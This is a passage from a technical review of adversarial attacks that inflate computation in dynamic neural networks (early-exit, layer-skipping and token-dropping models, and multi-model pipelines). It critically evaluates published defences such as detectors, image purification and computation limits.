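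That makes the router an obvious target. If an attacker can make an altered image look unaltered to the router, the network will process it with the less robust settings. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding the router's training loss to the attack's objective. Accuracy under attack rose to 54.07%, which they take as evidence of robustness. But an attacker who knows about the router can always ignore it, so a well-tuned attack should do at least as much damage as the ordinary one. The combined objective more likely diverted the attack from causing wrong answers. The router needs a stronger test, especially since MagNet, an earlier defence built around a detector, failed once attackers took the detector into account.

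In *FLOAT*, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues avoid this weakness by leaving the choice to the user. Their network also has two sets of normalisation layers, and its robust mode adds scaled random noise to the weights:

W′ = W + λ · α · η

The noise η has the same spread as the weights, training sets its scale α for each layer, and the user sets λ to 0 for ordinary images or 1 for attacked ones. Changing the image can't change λ. A 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

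| Mode | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (λ = 0) | 94.83% | 22.52% |
| Robust (λ = 1) | 89.1% | 56.71% |

If a user picks the ordinary mode and the network is then attacked, accuracy is 34 points lower than it would be in the robust mode. Kundu and colleagues suggest choosing λ automatically from the network's confidence in future. But DeepSloth shows that small changes to an image can easily alter confidence, so an attacker who manipulated the automatic choice could cause a similar loss.

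The experiments on AW-Net and FLOAT did not test whether attacks could increase computation. AW-Net runs in full on every image, so an attack has no computational savings to remove. Wei and colleagues report that it had 80.46% accuracy against DeepSloth, but they acknowledge that DeepSloth targets networks with exits, which AW-Net lacks. One version of FLOAT can run at half width, but the user, rather than the input, determines the width.

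SkipNet's collapse may also have come from a lack of separate normalisation layers for ordinary and attacked images. Kundu and colleagues point out that the two kinds of image can produce features with very different averages, and that one set of stored averages may work badly for both. Chen and colleagues retrained SkipNet on a mixture of the two, with unusually large changes to the attacked images. If the network stored one set of averages for the whole mixture, it would have scaled ordinary test images wrongly. The other four networks are also of types that normally contain normalisation layers. A researcher could check this explanation without retraining by recomputing the stored averages on unaltered images and measuring accuracy again.

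### Where to put the exits

Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, looked for design choices that make early-exit networks harder to attack. They compared early-exit versions of VGG-16, MobileNet and ResNet-56 without adversarial training, and recommended placing the first exit early and using more exits.

The advice about the first exit comes from label attacks computed on a different network from the one attacked. On CIFAR-10, more than 45% of the altered images failed to change the answer at VGG-16's first exit, which comes after only two layers. The other two networks have later first exits and did worse on average. But Haque and Yang did not vary the first exit's position within a single network, so the advantage may come from another feature of VGG-16. The advantage also depends on what the attacker knows. When Haque and Yang computed the attack on the same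 network without its exits, at least 77% of the altered images changed the answer at the first exit in every network.

The argument for more exits is based on a new attack, Early Attack, which makes all the early exits wrong while keeping the final answer the same. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 81% of images for ResNet-56, 35% for VGG-16 and 11% for MobileNet. Haque and Yang attribute the difference to the spacing of the exits, since MobileNet's last two are only two layers apart and tend to agree, while ResNet-56's are farther apart. Close spacing did not protect MobileNet on CIFAR-100, where the attack succeeded on 97% of images, compared with 96% for ResNet-56. Haque and Yang suggest that the larger final layer needed for 100 classes weakens the link between exits.

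Neither recommendation is based on an efficiency attack. Haque and Yang measured how label attacks affect which exit images take, and concluded that the slowdown was small. But under the single-step attack, 25% to 37% of altered CIFAR-10 images left MobileNet and VGG-16 more than one exit later than the originals. An earlier first exit could let an efficiency attack add more computation, because images that leave after two layers skip the most computation.

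### Applying these methods to SkipNet and BlockDrop

The training methods that do target computation are mostly for other kinds of model, such as Underload for object detectors, the changing pool of patches for A-ViT and the method that restored the exits of text classifiers. None of the experiments on these methods, or on RDI-Net, NEO-KD, AdvMoE, AW-Net or FLOAT, used SkipNet or BlockDrop. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that layer skipping could be combined with RDI-Net, but left this to future work.

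AdvMoE's alternating schedule looks the easiest to transfer, because BlockDrop already keeps its policy in a separate network. A retraining program could attack the policy and train it with the blocks frozen, then freeze the policy and train the blocks on both original and altered images. The policy would need a reward for correct answers and for skipping, because AdvMoE's routers don't control how much computation the network uses.

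## Defences that leave the trained weights unchanged

A developer can also protect a trained network while it runs, without changing its weights, by rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning every input before it reaches the network, or limiting the computation that any input can use. These defences cannot damage the weights, whereas SkipNet's retraining may have done so. They can still reduce accuracy, because a detector may reject ordinary images, cleaning removes useful detail, and a limit may stop the network before it has finished processing a difficult image.

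### Detecting altered images

Chen and colleagues built a detector for each of the five networks they had tried to retrain. Each detector runs only the network's first convolutional layer and passes the output to a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. If the total indicates an attack, the program stops before running the rest of the network. They trained each detector on 1,000 original images and 1,000 from DeepPerform's generator, then tested it on 1,000 new images of each kind.

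The table gives the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random original. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The last column compares the detector's running time with the network's average time on a CPU, assuming that Chen and colleagues timed both on the same processor.

| Network and dataset | AUC, combined limit | AUC, per-pixel limit | Added time |
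|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.9997 | 0.9637 | 3% |
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | 0.9967 | 0.9222 | under 0.1% |
| RaNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.0000 | 0.9465 | 1–2% |
| DeepShallow, CIFAR-100 | 0.5860 | 0.3773 | 15–19% |
| DeepShallow, SVHN | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 6–13% |

The article says that every AUC under the combined limit is above 0.99, but DeepShallow's on CIFAR-100 is 0.5860. DeepShallow's other score is 0.3773, while guessing would score about 0.5. With 2,000 test images, that gap is too large to be chance, so there may be an error in the data or the program.

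For SkipNet, detection looks far better than retraining. An AUC does not give the share of original images that the detector would reject, but that share can be roughly estimated if the scores of original and altered images follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.9997, the detector could then catch 95% of altered images while rejecting fewer than 0.1% of originals, and SkipNet would keep almost all of its 92.34% accuracy. With an AUC of 0.9637, catching 95% would mean rejecting about 19% of originals. Detection is easier under the combined limit because the changes to SkipNet's images were more than five times as large in Euclidean length.

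Chen and colleagues recommend the detector for robots because a robot's camera produces many nearly identical frames, so losing one does little harm. But an attacker who could alter every frame would still leave the robot without usable images.

Each detector was tested only on images from DeepPerform, which also supplied its training images. An attacker who knew about the detector could train the generator to avoid detection by adding the detector's score to the generator's loss. The gradient would be easy to compute, since it passes through only one layer and a weighted sum.

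SVM detectors did much worse in the 2025 tests by Rathnasuriya and colleagues, even without such an attacker. Their accuracy on captioning models and early-exit classifiers ranged from 51% to 85.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Cleaning the images first made the detectors worse. For one captioning model, the detector correctly identified about 65% of both original and altered images. After JPEG compression, it identified 87.3% of originals but only 29.1% of altered images, because it labelled most images of both kinds as clean. For another model, smoothing reduced the detector's accuracy on altered images to 1.8%, with an average confidence of 91%. A developer using both defences should therefore run the detector before cleaning the image.

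### Cleaning images

JPEG compression rounds away fine detail, and smoothing replaces each pixel with a value based on its neighbours. Either can erase a small change added by an attacker. Rathnasuriya and colleagues tried both on an early-exit ResNet-56 under the DeepSloth attack. The last column of the table is derived from the efficacy scores.

| Images given to ResNet-56 | Accuracy | Efficacy | Share of full computation |
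|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.99% | 0.54 | 46% |
| Altered by DeepSloth | 19.85% | 0.01 | 99% |
| Altered, then JPEG | 52.19% | 0.08 | 92% |
| Altered, then smoothing | 57.13% | 0.33 | 67% |

Smoothing restored about 60% of the lost savings and JPEG only 13%, although both recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. On a captioning model, the NICGSlowDown attack lengthened captions from 10.7 to 62 tokens. JPEG brought them back to 11, while smoothing helped only a little. The shortened captions were still poor, with a BLEU score (overlap with reference captions) of 0.077, compared with 0.16 for original images and zero under attack. Both methods left the results on original images essentially unchanged.

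*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) combines three image transformations to protect vision transformers that drop tokens. It first resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, then crops or pads it to its original size. This shifts the attacker's changes relative to the squares that become tokens. Next, it applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3×3 square around it. A pixel of brightness 140 among eight neighbours between 98 and 103 would end up close to 100. Finally, it compresses the image as a JPEG at quality 75.

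MOAT was tested on Adaptive Token Sampling (ATS), which scores each token's importance and draws tokens at random in proportion to the scores. When a few tokens have high scores, the draws pick them repeatedly and most other tokens drop out. The DeSparsify attack evens out the scores, so the draws pick many different tokens and the network has to process more of them. The tests used two sizes of transformer and 500 ImageNet images.

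| Setting | DeiT-Small, accuracy | DeiT-Small, GFLOPs | DeiT-Tiny, accuracy | DeiT-Tiny, GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens kept, original images | 83.3% | 4.54 | 78.8% | 1.23 |
| ATS, original images | 83.5% | 3.12 | 79.0% | 0.83 |
| ATS, attacked images | 65.1% | 3.98 | 55.4% | 1.05 |
| ATS with MOAT, attacked images | 73.7% | 3.26 | 64.8% | 0.87 |
| ATS with MOAT, original images | 76.5% | 3.16 | 67.4% | 0.83 |

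MOAT removed most of the extra computation caused by the attack. According to the abstract, it keeps the increase within 3.4%, but that figure matches the percentage-point drop in computational savings. With MOAT, total computation under attack was 4.5% to 4.8% higher than without an attack.

Clean accuracy fell by 7.0 points for DeiT-Small and 11.6 for DeiT-Tiny, which is within the range of losses from adversarial training in the object detectors. This loss also makes the larger network hard to justify. DeiT-Small with ATS and MOAT scored 76.5% on clean images using 3.16 GFLOPs, while DeiT-Tiny with all its tokens scored 78.8% using 1.23 GFLOPs, which is 61% less computation, and has no savings for an attacker to remove.

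Milder settings look like a better choice than the ones Goyal and colleagues adopted. With resizing between 0.95 and 1.05 and JPEG quality 90, DeiT-Small scored 79.1% on original images and 76.5% under attack. By their measure, the attack removed 12.1% of the savings, compared with 7.5% under the adopted settings, a difference of about 2% in total computation. Heavy filtering and compression reduced the attack's effect to 2.3% but cut accuracy on original images to 51.4%.

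MOAT itself uses a negligible 0.007 GFLOPs per image. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, is a stronger way to clean images. According to Goyal and colleagues, it uses 594 GFLOPs per image, about 130 times as many as DeiT-Small.

### Attackers who know the transformation

Goyal and colleagues argue that random resizing and JPEG's rounding would make a direct attack on MOAT take a lot of computation, but they did not try one. Attackers have standard ways around both. They can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and they can average the gradient over many random resizings to find a change that works for most of the sizes the program might choose.

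*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) used both techniques in label attacks on four ImageNet classifiers. JPEG compression gave some protection against attackers who did not know about it; for example, one vision transformer kept 35.45% accuracy under projected gradient descent. Against an attacker who did know, accuracy was zero on all four networks. A defence that applies several random transformations did little better, with accuracy of 0% to 11%.

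Guesmi and Shafique's defence puts small trained filters in front of the classifier, whose weights stay frozen. Training pushes the filters' gradients in different directions, so that an attacker learns less by averaging over them. The protected networks had a clean accuracy of 80% to 85%. Their accuracy was 48% to 57% under the more damaging of the two attacks tailored to the filters. With ordinary adversarial training of the filters alone, accuracy under a tailored attack was below 10%.

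Newer results support the same conclusion. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested an AI agent that must pick a requested product from five on a web page while an attacker alters the photo of a wrong one. The changes could be large, up to 64 of 255 brightness steps.

| Defence | Loss on original pages | Correct choices, attacker unaware of defence | Correct choices, attacker aware |
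|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purification | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purification, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

With JPEG compression or added noise as the defence, an informed attacker pushed the agent's accuracy below the 20% expected from random choice. The purifiers were much more robust, but the version in the third row took about a second per pass on a data-centre graphics card, which rules it out for protecting a network meant to save computation.

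An attacker does not need to know the exact JPEG quality a defence uses. In a separate test, the agent answered questions about text in photographs. Compressing the photographs at JPEG quality 20 kept the agent's accuracy at 66.9% against attacks built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. When Lin and colleagues added an attack built for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%.

Both studies measured wrong answers, so they do not show how much extra computation an informed attacker could cause. The same techniques should work for efficiency attacks, because these also follow gradients and MOAT consists of the kinds of step the techniques were designed to get around. But MOAT might lose less of its protection than JPEG did in these tests, because an attack on ATS has to shift the scores of many tokens together, while a label attack needs only one wrong answer. Until someone tests MOAT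 against attackers who know it is there, its results apply only to attackers who do not.

### Cleaning text with a chatbot

WAFFLE slows down early-exit classifiers by altering their input texts. Most of the altered texts contain grammatical errors, so Coalson and colleagues tried correcting them. They asked ChatGPT to fix 50 altered texts from each of two tasks, then gave the results to a 12-layer classifier called PastFuture. The tasks were MNLI, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP, judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

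| Task | Average exit layer, altered → corrected | Accuracy, altered → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 11.5 → 7.5 | 54% → 66% |
| QQP | 9.6 → 7.1 | 56% → 80% |

The classifier recovered most of its speed, since its efficacy on unaltered text corresponds to an average exit at about layer 6.5. Accuracy recovered only in part. The undefended model scored 86% on MNLI and 92% on QQP, and the gain on MNLI amounts to six more correct answers out of 50. Grammarly, a conventional grammar checker, had almost no effect on either speed or accuracy. (The article appears to have swapped the names of the two tasks in its Grammarly results.)

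This correction is a poor way to save computation. It lets a small classifier run a few layers fewer, but it requires running a far larger model on every text, including those that nobody has attacked. It could be worthwhile if a chatbot already processes the text for another reason.

Coalson and colleagues give no results for correcting unaltered texts, so the loss in clean accuracy is unknown. It would be severe for some tasks, such as CoLA, which they attacked with WAFFLE. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and correcting the sentence first would remove the errors the model must detect. They also did not test an attacker who anticipates the correction and makes only grammatical substitutions. This would leave the chatbot with nothing obvious to fix, though the attack might then cause less slowdown.

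### Limits on computation

A fixed limit is the only one of these defences that gives a guarantee. If the program enforces a maximum number of blocks, layers or tokens, no input can exceed it, however much the attacker knows.

*DeSparsify* (2024), which introduced the attack of that name, proposes such a limit for vision transformers. The developer runs the network on a set of ordinary images and sets each block's limit to the average number of tokens still active there. When an image exceeds the limit, the program removes the surplus tokens, either at random or according to a confidence score. With ATS, the limit reduced computation on attacked images from 4.2 to 3.17 GFLOPs, close to the 3.09 used on original images.

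Setting the limit at the average also affects ordinary images. Suppose four images would keep 60, 80, 120 and 140 tokens in some block, an average of 100. A limit of 100 doesn't affect the first two but takes 20 tokens from the third and 40 from the fourth, which are probably the crowded or unusual images that most need the computation. Goyal and colleagues also object that a limit may remove informative tokens from complex images. Average clean accuracy could hide the damage, because the easy images would be unaffected.

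A higher limit affects fewer of the difficult images but lets an attacker force more computation. In this example, a limit of 140 would not affect any of the four images, but an attacker could then raise the average from 100 to 140. DeepPerform raised SkipNet's average computation almost to that of the most demanding ordinary test image, so a limit that never affected an ordinary image would have stopped very little of the attack.

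When the budget runs out, an early-exit network can return the prediction of the latest exit it has reached. That prediction is less reliable than the final one would have been for a difficult but unaltered image, and it may be nearly useless for a DeepSloth image, because the attack targets those early exits. A skipping network would have to skip all its remaining blocks. SkipNet's gates operate in sequence, so it would always lose the last blocks, even if they mattered more than some it had already run. BlockDrop scores every block before the main network starts, so it could drop those with the lowest scores instead.

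An attacker can also exploit a limit on computation to reduce accuracy. If the program removes tokens over the limit at random, it may discard the part of the image that shows the object. A rule based on ATS's importance scores would barely distinguish between tokens once DeSparsify had evened out the scores.

Some mechanisms for dropping tokens are harder to attack in the first place. *DeSparsify* reports that mechanisms with more parameters resisted better, and that ATS, whose attention scores were not trained for the purpose, was less vulnerable still. (The 2026 survey by Goyal and colleagues cites the same discussion but calls mechanisms like ATS more brittle, which reverses the original finding.)

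### Pipelines of several models

Many real systems pass the output of one model to others. In a traffic-monitoring pipeline, a detector finds cars and people, then sends each car to a number-plate reader and each person to a face recogniser. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attacked such pipelines by making the detector report more of the objects that go to the model that uses the most compute. In the paper's example, the plate reader used about 332 GFLOPs per car and the face recogniser about 10 per person, so the attack made the detector report many cars that weren't there.

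They tested several common ways of managing load on a pipeline of fully trained models. The program can ignore detections below a confidence threshold, process detections in batches, or put them in a queue of limited length and drop those that don't fit. The table shows the results for ten images.

| Images and defence | Images per second | Plates processed | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
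| Original images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attacked, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attacked, higher confidence threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attacked, threshold and batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attacked, batches and limited queue | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| Attacked, all three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

The higher threshold did little because the detector assigns high confidence to the phantom cars the attack creates. Only the limited queue restored a useful speed, by dropping about 96% of the detections. Li and colleagues describe this as a loss of data, since a traffic camera would then fail to record most passing vehicles. However, nearly all the dropped detections must have been phantoms, because the original images produced only six plates to read. The harm depends on how many of those six the queue dropped. If it dropped real and phantom cars at the same rate, it probably lost nearly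 all six.

Li and colleagues also tested noise, smoothing and an SVM detector on a mix of attacked and ordinary images. Without an attack or a defence, the pipeline processed 0.662 images per second. The table gives averages over five runs of 100 images each.

| Defence | Images per second, 1 attacked in 100 | Images per second, 10 attacked in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Added noise | 0.579 | 0.160 |
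| Smoothing | 0.523 | 0.183 |
| SVM detector | 0.523 | 0.175 |
| Batches and higher threshold | 0.686 | 0.111 |

One attacked image in a hundred was enough to halve the speed, so a detector has to catch almost every attack to be useful. With ten attacked images, the SVM caught eight in every run, but the two it missed added about 1,900 plates to read and cut the speed to a quarter of normal. With one attacked image, the SVM caught it in three of five runs, which restored normal speed in those runs.

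Noise and smoothing slowed the pipeline by less than 5% on original images, but Li and colleagues did not report how either defence affected accuracy. The attacks do not appear to have been tailored to these defences, so an attacker who knew about them would probably do more damage.

Li and colleagues conclude that none of these defences controls the step under attack, the choice of model for each detection. They propose, but have not tested, a separate budget for each route based on its share of normal traffic, monitoring for unusual use of compute-heavy routes, and stricter checks before an input can enter one. A budget for the plate reader would keep the pipeline running and make the attack visible to the operator, but the program would still have to choose a few cars from more than 900 detections per image. Since the phantoms have high confidence scores, it would need other evidence,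 perhaps whether the same car appeared in the previous frame.
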